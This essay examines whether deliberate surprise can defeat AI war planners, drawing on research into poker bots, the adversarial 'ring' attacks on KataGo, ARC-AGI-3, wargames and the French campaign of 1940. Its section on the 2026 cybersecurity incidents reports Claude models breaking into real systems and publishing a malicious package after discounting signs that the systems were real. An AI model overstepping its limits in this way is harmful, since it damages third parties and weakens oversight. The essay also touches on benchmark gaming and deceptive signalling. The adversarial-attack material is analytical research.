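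The best programs solved a smaller version of this game. Their designers grouped similar cards and allowed only a few bets, such as the size of the pot or all of a player's chips. Through self-play, the programs reached a strategy close to an equilibrium of the smaller game. When an opponent made any other bet, the programs rounded it to a similar one allowed in the smaller game.

Rounding an opponent's bet can lose a program money. Suppose there is $10 in the pot in the last round of betting and an opponent bets $10. Calling risks $10 to win $20, which is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above one in three. If the opponent bets $20, calling risks $20 to win $30, so the chance must be above 40%. A program that treats the $20 bet as a $10 bet will call with a hand that wins 35% of the time and lose an average of 0.65 × $20 − 0.35 × $30 = $2.50, whereas folding would lose nothing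 more. Rounding a bet up causes the opposite mistake, because the program folds hands that it should play.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from such errors. Their attacking program has access to the bot's strategy. At the start of a hand, it treats all the pairs of cards the bot could hold as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it updates these probabilities according to how often the bot's strategy would take that action with each pair. If the bot always raises with two aces but raises with a weak hand only one time in ten, a raise multiplies the odds of the aces against the weak hand by ten. The attacker then estimates the average gain from each bet it could make, assuming nobody bets again, and chooses the bet with the highest estimate. The method is crude, so a perfect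 attacker would win at least as much.

Lisý and Bowling tested their attacker on a poker program that distinguished every combination of cards but knew only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. The best possible opponent limited to those actions could win 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their attacker, under the same limit, lost 536 thousandths per hand. When they gave it 56 bet sizes to use in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand, more than three times the 750 that a player would lose by folding every hand.

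The attacker still won 1,849 with only the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Lisý and Bowling also tested a version of the program that rounded bets by choosing at random between nearby known sizes, but the loss fell only to about 1,981. Each bet size missing from the program's model was in effect a change of the rules, even though poker allows it. The result fits the theory's prediction that good training within a model gives little protection against actions outside it.

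But the main weakness of the programs that actually entered competitions was the way they grouped cards, not missing bets. They treated different hands as if they were the same, and so made large errors even when the opponent used only bets that were in their models. Lisý and Bowling tested four of these programs, and each lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand. One of them, the 2014 version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, lost about as much when the attacker used only bets from Hyperborean's own model as when the attacker had all 56.

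The competition results did not show this. Less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs of 2016 in their matches against each other. They made similar simplifications, and none was designed to look for the others' mistakes. Military buyers should be wary of judging a planner by its record against other planners of the same type.

### How Libratus answered an unexpected bet

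Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built, dealt with missing bets by calculating during the game. It worked in four steps:

1. Before the match, Libratus solved a simplified version of the whole game, which gave it a rough strategy called a blueprint.
2. When a hand reached the third round of betting, it built a more detailed model of the rest of that hand, without grouping cards together.
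3. When the opponent made a bet, it put that exact amount into the model and computed a new strategy from that point on.
4. It did the same after every later bet in the hand.

Step 3 is difficult because, in a game with hidden cards, the best way to play the rest of a hand depends on what the opponent could have done instead. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin. Ann sees how it lands, but Bob doesn't. She can sell the coin, which brings her 50 cents if it shows heads and costs her 50 cents if it shows tails. Or she can make Bob guess how it landed, winning $1 if he is wrong and losing $1 if he is right. Bob's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Making him guess then gains Ann an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 50 cents with heads and loses her an average of 50 cents with tails, the same as selling. If the two sale prices were swapped, Bob should guess heads three quarters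 of the time, although the guessing game itself would be unchanged.

A program that looked only at the guessing game could not find Bob's best strategy. Libratus therefore used its blueprint to estimate how much each hand the opponent might hold was worth before the unexpected bet. In the new calculation, the opponent could take this amount instead of continuing. This pushed Libratus towards responses that made the unexpected bet no more profitable than the moves the opponent had passed up.

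Brown and Sandholm tested this method in a smaller poker game, where one player's model lacked a bet of three quarters of the pot. Rounding that bet to a size in the model left the player exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Recalculating with their best method reduced this to 119, a cut of about 90%.

In January 2017 Libratus played four top specialists in this form of poker. The players split $200,000 in prize money according to how well they did, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in all.

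Libratus's victory is the clearest case of a machine coping with moves its original model left out. Four experts, each with a financial incentive and thousands of hands to play, did not find a weakness large enough to win. Libratus may still have had a large weakness, since the competition programs also did well against opponents who could not find theirs. It also had an important advantage over a military planner, because the size of each bet was immediately available to it and the rules of poker determined exactly what that bet would do to the pot. When an unfamiliar aircraft appears, a military planner may have no information about its range or what it carries.

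### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go is the game where a strange strategy has worked best against a strong machine. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, learned the game mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

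Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. They used the following method:

- The adversary began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, not against itself. It learned only from its own side of the games.
- When it looked ahead, it asked KataGo's network how KataGo would reply. A normal Go program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
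- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions, and to versions that searched more.

The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they did not use the network's internal numbers. Like any Go player, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

The adversary first won by leaving a few stones in KataGo's territory. This got KataGo to pass too early, and the game ended with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against a version of KataGo that did no search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo had received. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and ran their method again.

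The second adversary found the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, fails to save this large group, and usually loses the game. The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

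The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. When players alternate moving first, an equilibrium player wins at least half of its games on average against any opponent. KataGo won about 3% against the adversary, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points, despite years of improvement and thousands of victories.

The attack's steps are regular enough for people to learn. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can carry them out without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs. The adversary also beat other strong Go programs that it had never trained against. An attacker without access to the target system may therefore be able to practise on a similar one, at least if both learned the same game in much the same way.

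### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers knew about the ring by the end of 2022. If the only problem had been a lack of rings in the machine's training, they could have fixed it by adding some. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

**Training on known positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found new variations. The original adversary then stopped winning altogether. But Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo and brought its win rate back up to 92%, with only slight changes to its strategy. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

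They also found a new weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, in a position where it would need to capture one back. The rules of Go forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal that marks the forbidden moves. The developer added examples of both new attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, another version of the ring attack was beating KataGo in most games.

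Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, an adversary trained to beat the current KataGo, and then KataGo trained to beat that adversary, playing 18% of its games against it and the rest against itself. KataGo learned to win over 95% of games against each new adversary and kept beating the earlier ones. The researchers then trained a separate adversary, which won 81% of its games against the defended KataGo with less than 5% of the computing power that KataGo had used. Its strategy was another form of the ring.

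KataGo's network processes the board in small overlapping patches, which might explain why it has trouble with a large ring. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake both sides make.

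The table shows how the attacks fared at different depths of search. About 64 positions per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

| KataGo version | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on known positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
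| December 2023, trained on known positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences did help. The attackers' win rates were lower against a defended KataGo that searches deeply, and Tseng and colleagues needed more computing power to train attacks against deeper search. Still, even a 42% loss rate would be surprising for an expert player facing an opponent this weak.

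These results complicate the idea that a surprise stops working once the other side has found the right explanation. The people training KataGo had the explanation and could state it in a sentence, but thousands of examples taught KataGo to handle particular rings, not a general rule. Human players find the variations subtle and no harder to defend against, but KataGo treated a slightly different ring as new.

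### Odd moves and systematic search

How strange a move looks to people has little to do with how well it works against a machine. Kasparov's 1.d3 would surprise any chess fan, but Deep Blue coped with it. KataGo loses to a ring of stones that an amateur Go player would find unremarkable. A commander who wants to surprise an AI planner could easily commit large resources to a spectacular move that the machine handles well, when an ordinary-looking one would have beaten it.

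The successful attackers found the machine's weaknesses before relying on them. Lisý and Bowling's program could query its opponent's response with every possible hand. Wang and colleagues could try any position on KataGo's network. Kasparov had much less information, but in 1996 he too won after studying how the machine played. In 1997 he faced a heavily revised Deep Blue that IBM had prepared in secret. Afterwards he challenged IBM to another match and asked to see the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance.

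Go also shows that skill in ordinary play is a poor guide to exploitability. KataGo played far above human level but was still very exploitable. Judging by the missing poker bets, changing the rules may still be the surer way to beat a well-trained machine, but the cyclic attack used only moves that had always been in KataGo's model.

Such weaknesses are also getting easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which trained systems fail in multiplayer games. It keeps a varied collection of the most damaging situations found so far and alters them to find worse ones. Wang and colleagues had to train an attacker for each target, but MADRID needs no such training and isn't tied to one type of system. A planner's owner can also use this kind of tool, and has better access to the planner than an opponent does.

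### What a rival in war would lack

The KataGo adversary could lose as many games as it needed to while it learned, because each loss used up only computing time. A rival in war can't fight thousands of practice campaigns against the enemy's real planner, so it would have to practise on a copy in a simulator. That copy would be hard to get, because armed forces keep their planners, weapon data and current intelligence secret, whereas anyone can download KataGo for free. If the planner is built on a commercial language model, the rival may be able to query the same model, but it would still lack the other parts of the system.

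The rules of Go are the same in the laboratory and in a match, so a trick that works on a copy of KataGo works on the original. A military simulator only approximates war. An attack that wins in a rival's simulator may depend on an error in it, such as a simulated radar that misses low-flying aircraft more often than the real one does, in which case the attack will fail in a real war. This uncertainty affects the defender too. Libratus could calculate a sound reply to any bet because it had the complete rules of poker, but a planner facing an unknown weapon can't do that.

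KataGo also stayed fixed while its attackers trained, and it does not learn between moves. A military staff may change its planner's data, software or instructions at any time without the enemy knowing, and an attack tuned to last month's version may fail. The KataGo results suggest that small updates won't always stop an attack, since the original adversary became effective again after a little extra training. But that training required access to the new version.

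An attacker has one advantage in war, because a single early success may be enough. Kasparov needed to win several games, and the poker professionals needed an advantage over thousands of hands. An attack that works only 56% of the time, like the one on the May 2024 KataGo, could be worth trying in war if a failure did the attacker little harm.

The other large difference is that no person could approve or reject KataGo's moves in these experiments. An amateur who understood rings would have seen the danger in time. A staff officer might likewise catch an AI planner's blunder, though the weak point of a campaign plan is rarely as easy to see as a ring of stones.

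## Can current AI models deal with events that have no precedent?

KataGo learned a single game, and its blind spot lay within the rules of that game. A planner built on a large language model has learned from text on almost every subject. To surprise it, a rival needs an event that is unlike almost anything in that text and that the model fails to make sense of. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that machine learning makes this kind of failure unavoidable in war. If this is right, induced novelty should work against any planner of this type, however large the model and however much data it is given.

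### The argument from abduction

Hunter and Bowen's argument depends on abduction, which means reasoning from a puzzling fact to its best explanation. *Creative leaps in theory* uses the example of a shop to distinguish abduction from the other two kinds of inference. In abduction, a customer notices how someone is dressed and concludes, possibly wrongly, that this person works there. Induction generalises from cases, as when four of the ten people in the shop wear the same clothes and the customer concludes that people dressed like that must be employees. Deduction starts from a rule, such as that employees wear name badges, and looks for people who fit it. In Scenario Zero, the simulated raid on an ammunition store, the puzzling fact is the loss of a jet on a course that used to be safe, and the explanation is a missile with a longer range.

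The argument has four steps:

1. Decisions in war demand abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can replace the other.
4. More data or computing power therefore cannot make AI fit for command, at the tactical or the strategic level.

Soldiers' accounts support the claim that war demands abduction. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) makes much the same argument as Hunter and Bowen, and quotes the Duke of Wellington's description of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". It also cites Lawrence Freedman's history of command since the Korean War, which found no meaningful pattern in commanders' decisions. A system that works from patterns would have little to learn from those decisions.

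Gallitelli (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that predictions based only on past experience cannot anticipate when an enemy will act unconventionally. One of his examples is Ukraine's fierce resistance to the Russian invasion of February 2022. But the analysts who misjudged Ukraine were people, so the example illustrates a limit that human staffs share with machines.

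Abduction also involves two tasks, and computers are plainly good at one of them, comparing explanations that have already been proposed. Suppose a staff puts the chance that the enemy has a longer-range missile at 1 in 100. Such a missile would hit a passing jet half the time, and mechanical faults bring down one jet in 1,000. Before the flight, the chance of losing the jet to a new missile is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and to a fault about 0.001. After one loss, the missile is about five times as likely an explanation as a fault. After a second loss on the same route, it is about 2,500 times as likely.

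A pocket calculator is enough to choose between explanations in this way, but somebody first had to list the missile as one of them. Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest against machines that have to come up with the explanation themselves.

Hunter and Bowen's argument is weakest in its claim that machine learning relies on induction. This fairly describes training, which adjusts a network to fit past cases, but the trained network may still be able to do more than generalise from those cases when it runs. People also learn to reason from past experience, and can then explain something new. Likewise, a network rewarded for solving thousands of unfamiliar puzzles might learn a general method of proposing a rule, testing it and dropping it if it fails. Hunter and Bowen could answer that the network would only be repeating explanations similar to some in its training data. Experiments can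 test this by putting a model in situations where no stored explanation fits.

They also raise a mathematical objection, undecidability, which they call the biggest hurdle. They cite research on the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose rules let players, in principle, build a working computer out of cards, so no procedure can determine who will win from every possible position. War is presumably no simpler. But people can't solve undecidable problems either, and a commander only has to do better than the enemy.

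Hunter and Bowen were writing in 2023 about "narrow" AI, and they dismissed general AI as science fiction. A defender could say that their argument still holds for narrow AI and that the models of 2026 are no longer narrow, but then the argument would not apply to the planners a rival will face.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give a similar warning from economics. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgment as deciding what outcomes are worth. A planner that expects a raid to destroy the store and lose two aircraft has made a prediction, but whether the store is worth two aircraft is a judgment. They argue that judgment becomes more valuable as machines lower the price of prediction, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add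 that war may lack the good data and clear judgment that machine prediction needs.

They sort military tasks by these two requirements:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

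This position is less sweeping than Hunter and Bowen's because it makes the value of AI depend on the task. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem by using tactics that are hard to detect, pursuing aims that nobody anticipated or poisoning data. This induced novelty moves planning from the left-hand column of the table to the right.

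In the 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated combat. Hunter and Bowen report that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that much can be learned about war from this result, because a simpler threat fooled the program after it had become too used to complex ones.

People do not clearly predict better than machines when data are sparse, since the lack of data hurts them too. At Nellis, the AI tools handled an unfamiliar briefing better than the human planners did. The case for relying on people is stronger when a new event raises a question of value. If the enemy moves its launchers onto hospital grounds and the AI planner's orders do not cover hospitals, a language model can estimate the casualties and set out arguments on both sides, but it has no authority to decide what its government should care about. The staff would have to refer the question to their superiors,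 and the enemy would gain time even if every prediction were right.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

The best evidence on whether models can explain the unfamiliar comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's own account of the test, describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by experiment. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

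The designers worked hard to make the games novel. They ruled out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. They considered two of their own games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it could be kept only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before.

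The score for each level compares the number of actions the model took with a typical number for the people who finished it:

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person, so one that finished every level just inside that limit would have scored about 4%. In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Scores this low mean that the models left most of the test unfinished, not just that they were slow.

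At that point the results seemed to support Hunter and Bowen. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to existing knowledge of a subject. One of its experiments also suggested this. Researchers wrote a harness (the software around a model) with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

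### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted set-up preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes Sol's low score to the loss of this reasoning after each action. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model therefore gets very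 different results depending on the software around it. A planner that forgets why it rejected an explanation will waste time on it again, but engineers can fix that without changing the logic of machine learning.

ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra turns an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invents its own shorthand to keep track of them. In one game it noted the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, then worked out which control performed which operation. This is abduction in the ordinary sense, since the model started from unexplained effects and came up with rules that accounted for them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

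The later models may have practised for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation warned in its account of ARC-AGI-3 that developers could generate huge numbers of lookalike tasks and train on them, and it believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, whether intentionally or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' own colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Such practice may explain some of the jump in 2026. But the owners of a war planner could also train it on invented wars, and each new type of invented war would leave a rival with fewer options that were truly new to the planner.

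The skill is also spreading beyond the largest companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that all the winning systems are open source and run offline. A military that can't send secret data to a commercial model could build on these systems.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, called the system impressive and accepted that it builds symbolic models of the games. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects plenty of problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

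A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would leave doubt about whether a model could deal with unprecedented events in war. The games pause while the model thinks, a failed experiment uses up only a few moves, and every game has a solution that people can find within about 20 minutes. In war, testing a theory about a missile's range may mean losing an aircraft, and the result may still be ambiguous. Nobody designed the games to defeat a particular model, either. The foundation tests commercial models on a set of 55 games. A model that failed one in 20 games of this kind would still have about a 6% chance of completing all 55, so even a perfect score could hide weak spots.

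On the other hand, few surprises in war are as unfamiliar to a planner as these games are to a model. A longer-range missile still obeys the laws of physics, and the enemy still has goals. Training gives a language model a great deal of knowledge about both physics and human goals.

### Forecasting what has not happened yet

Forecasting contests test models on real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson treats as a statistical tie (*FutureEval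 Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

These results weaken the claim that a system trained on the past fails when it faces new events. The best bots now weigh evidence about future events about as well as professionals do. But in a forecasting contest, whoever wrote the question has already thought of the possibility, such as a government falling by June, and the forecaster only has to estimate how likely it is. A rival who plans a real surprise hopes that nobody will think of it. An AI planner could write thousands of its own questions, but forecasting scores don't measure whether the important one would be among them.

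Averages also hide the failures that matter most in war planning. A forecaster can win a contest despite giving a 2% chance to the one event that decides a war, because a single miss has little effect on an average over hundreds of questions.

GPT-6 Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a model trained on existing work can produce results that nobody had written down. The same ability might help a planner surprise its enemy, though Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that their training and experience suggest is wrong. A rival that relies on novelty should consider that the side using the AI planner may try something new first.

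### When models explain the evidence away

In some of the most worrying failures of 2026, models had the evidence they needed but still drew the wrong conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models saw signs that the systems were real but discounted them. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

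The correct explanation was fairly simple, that the test contained a mistake. The models had probably encountered far more simulated targets than real ones, and an instruction they relied on also suggested that the target was simulated. They inferred the wrong explanation because they gave that instruction too much weight. A war planner might likewise rely on a briefing that gives enemy missiles a range of 50 km, and explain away each aircraft lost beyond that range. The rival wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because the planner's own staff would have supplied the false belief.

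Chatbots have also denied real events because the events were too surprising. In January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. WIRED asked several chatbots about the capture within hours, and its article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) reported that ChatGPT denied it, while Claude and Gemini confirmed it. A model learns about events after its training only if it looks them up or someone tells it, so a chatbot that answers from memory will treat a surprising recent event as a false rumour.

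Access to current news largely solves this problem for a chatbot, but the first reports of an unprecedented attack to reach a headquarters will be few and contradictory, and some will be wrong. A planner is usually right to require strong evidence for strange claims, so it may, like a human staff, take longer to change its plan when a strange report is true.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a different weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

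These were research tasks, not war plans, but sticking with a first attempt would be dangerous in a planner. In a game, a wrong theory soon produces a move that fails, and the model has to revise it, but a campaign plan built on one can look sound for weeks. A planner that doesn't look for a second explanation on its own may keep the first until the enemy proves it wrong.

### Language models in wargames

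Wilcox and Metcalf base their case on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

The first exercise was a wargame about the Pacific for officers on a course for theatre army staff. Early on, one team asked Donovan for ideas and received a plan that looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team took about 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member deferred to the system because "the machine said it was okay", and the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

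In the second exercise, trainee army strategists drafted American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But the lead facilitator pointed out that neither the students nor Donovan had brought up Taiwan. The scenario hadn't mentioned Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could not raise a consideration that nothing it had been given suggested. They take this as evidence that generative AI cannot perform abduction.

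This conclusion goes too far. A possible war over Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in American defence writing, so the system failed to bring up a familiar possibility rather than a new one. The students missed it too. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, is also much weaker than the models of late 2026. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal.

The exercises are still useful evidence about teams of people and machines. In the Pacific game, the people who should have caught the machine's error adopted it. In the policy exercise, the machine did not fill the gap in the students' thinking. A rival can gain from either pattern with a move that isn't very original, as long as the people and the machine both leave it out.

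Neither exercise measured how a model responds when an opponent does something unexpected. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what the other side believed, and sometimes signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence.

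This should worry a rival who hopes that a shocking move will make an AI planner freeze or back down. A planner that can't interpret a move may still answer it with force, which could leave both sides worse off. But the models in Payne's simulated crisis chose from a known ladder of escalation. Even an unexpected step was already on that ladder, so the experiment can't show how the models would react to an action that nobody had listed.

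### Snow and cardboard boxes

The best-known stories about novelty defeating military AI are about perception, meaning the recognition of objects in sensor data. They provide little evidence about planning, and they are becoming dated.

Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. Maven, the American targeting system, was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The Pentagon has developed Maven considerably since then, so these figures may no longer hold. Snow also differs from a surprise that an enemy creates, although an enemy can choose to attack in it.

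*Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes an earlier DARPA test. For several days, engineers trained a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would have seen a moving box and gone to look. The system had learned to recognise a walking person, but it had not learned to treat unusual things in general as possible threats.

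The Marines' simple trick worked because of how engineers trained one component. Such a trick could also affect a planner indirectly. A language model might be able to infer that soldiers can hide under boxes, but if the detection system reports an empty field, the planner has nothing unusual to explain. A rival may therefore find it easier to keep an event out of the planner's data than to create one that the planner can't interpret.

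### Impossible in principle, or unreliable in practice?

Hunter and Bowen's claim that more data and computing power can't overcome the problem has not held up well. GPT-6 Astra, a product of machine learning, works out the rules of games that come without instructions and are designed to differ from anything public. Hunter and Bowen could rightly reply that war is much more open than these games, which are played on a grid of coloured cells. But the obstacles are then scarce feedback, hidden information and lack of time, which human commanders also face and which matter more in some surprises than in others.

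Their doubts about reliability are harder to dismiss. ARC-AGI-3 rewards models for finding an explanation when something visibly doesn't make sense. War may also require a planner to think of a danger before there is any sign of it, and none of these tests measures that well. The Anthropic cases show that a model can fail even when the signs are there. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* suggests that judging a model's reliability in isolation is less useful once the model is making plans or predicting what an enemy will do, because what matters then is how the people and the machine perform together.

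Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning also stands, even if machines can reason. A rival can still change the problem, and some changes will raise questions of value that only a government can settle.

Whether a rival's surprise works against an AI planner depends more on the feedback it produces than on how strange it is. A new weapon that destroys aircraft in plain view gives the planner clear, repeated evidence. Such evidence is used well by recent models, which may need fewer encounters than a human staff to learn from it. A surprise is more likely to work if its effects are slow or ambiguous, or if they contradict something the planner's own side has told it.

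## Was France beaten in 1940 by something its planners had never seen?

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Allies had the numerical advantage. *The Fall of France* (Correll, 2018) counts 151 Allied divisions on the Western Front against 135 German ones, and 3,254 French tanks against 2,439 German ones. Germany's quick victory over a larger force could suggest that it did something its enemy could not have foreseen.

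Researchers have used the 1940 campaign to think about machines that plan. Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985), in *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, studied it for the think tank RAND, which was developing war games in which computer programs played the opposing sides. The campaign is also unusually well documented, so we can check what the French expected, who warned them and how long they took to react.

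### What the Allies expected

France had protected its German border with the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that ended about 20 km east of Sedan, a town on the river Meuse. The Ardennes, an area of wooded hills in Luxembourg and southern Belgium, lay north of Sedan. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, expected the main German attack farther north, on the open plains of central Belgium.

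This was a sensible forecast. The Germans had come through Belgium in 1914, and the plains suited a large army better than forest roads did. French intelligence had excellent sources among Hitler's opponents in the German military, which gave the high command confidence that it could read German plans. Gamelin was right for several months. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, whom Correll quotes, found that the first three German drafts, from October 1939 to January 1940, put the main attack in Belgium.

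Gamelin also had reasons to fight in Belgium apart from his forecast. He thought the Allies were short of troops, and Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, shows that he hoped to add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions by advancing to meet them. A battle in Belgium would also keep the fighting out of France's industrial north and deny German bombers airfields close to Britain. He expected the battle where he wanted to fight it, so he had little incentive to question his forecast.

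### Three versions of one plan

Belgium was neutral and refused to let the Allies in before a German attack. Gamelin therefore planned an advance that would begin once the Germans invaded, and over the winter he moved its destination farther and farther from France.

| Plan | Date | Allied advance | Seventh Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaut | September 1939 | To the river Escaut, only 15 km for the British | Mostly in reserve near Reims |
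| Dyle | November 1939 | To the river Dyle, about 80 km on average | Northern end of the line, near Antwerp |
| Breda variant | March 1940 | As in the Dyle plan, and on into the Netherlands | Breda, an advance of about 160 km |

There were reasons for each step. The short march to the Escaut carried little danger from the air, but it gave up most of Belgium and would probably have rescued few Belgian units. The Dyle line was about 130 km shorter than the Escaut line and used defences the Belgians said they were building. At Breda the Seventh Army, one of the most mobile in France, could link up with the Dutch. Gamelin also hoped it might strike the flank of a German advance, much as Marshal Foch had counterattacked in 1918.

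This depleted the reserve. Jacobsen and colleagues count 22 reserve divisions on the north-eastern front, but seven belonged to the Seventh Army and five were there in case the Germans came through Switzerland, which left ten. Three of the ten were heavy armoured divisions, but one of these was not ready and another already had a task in Belgium.

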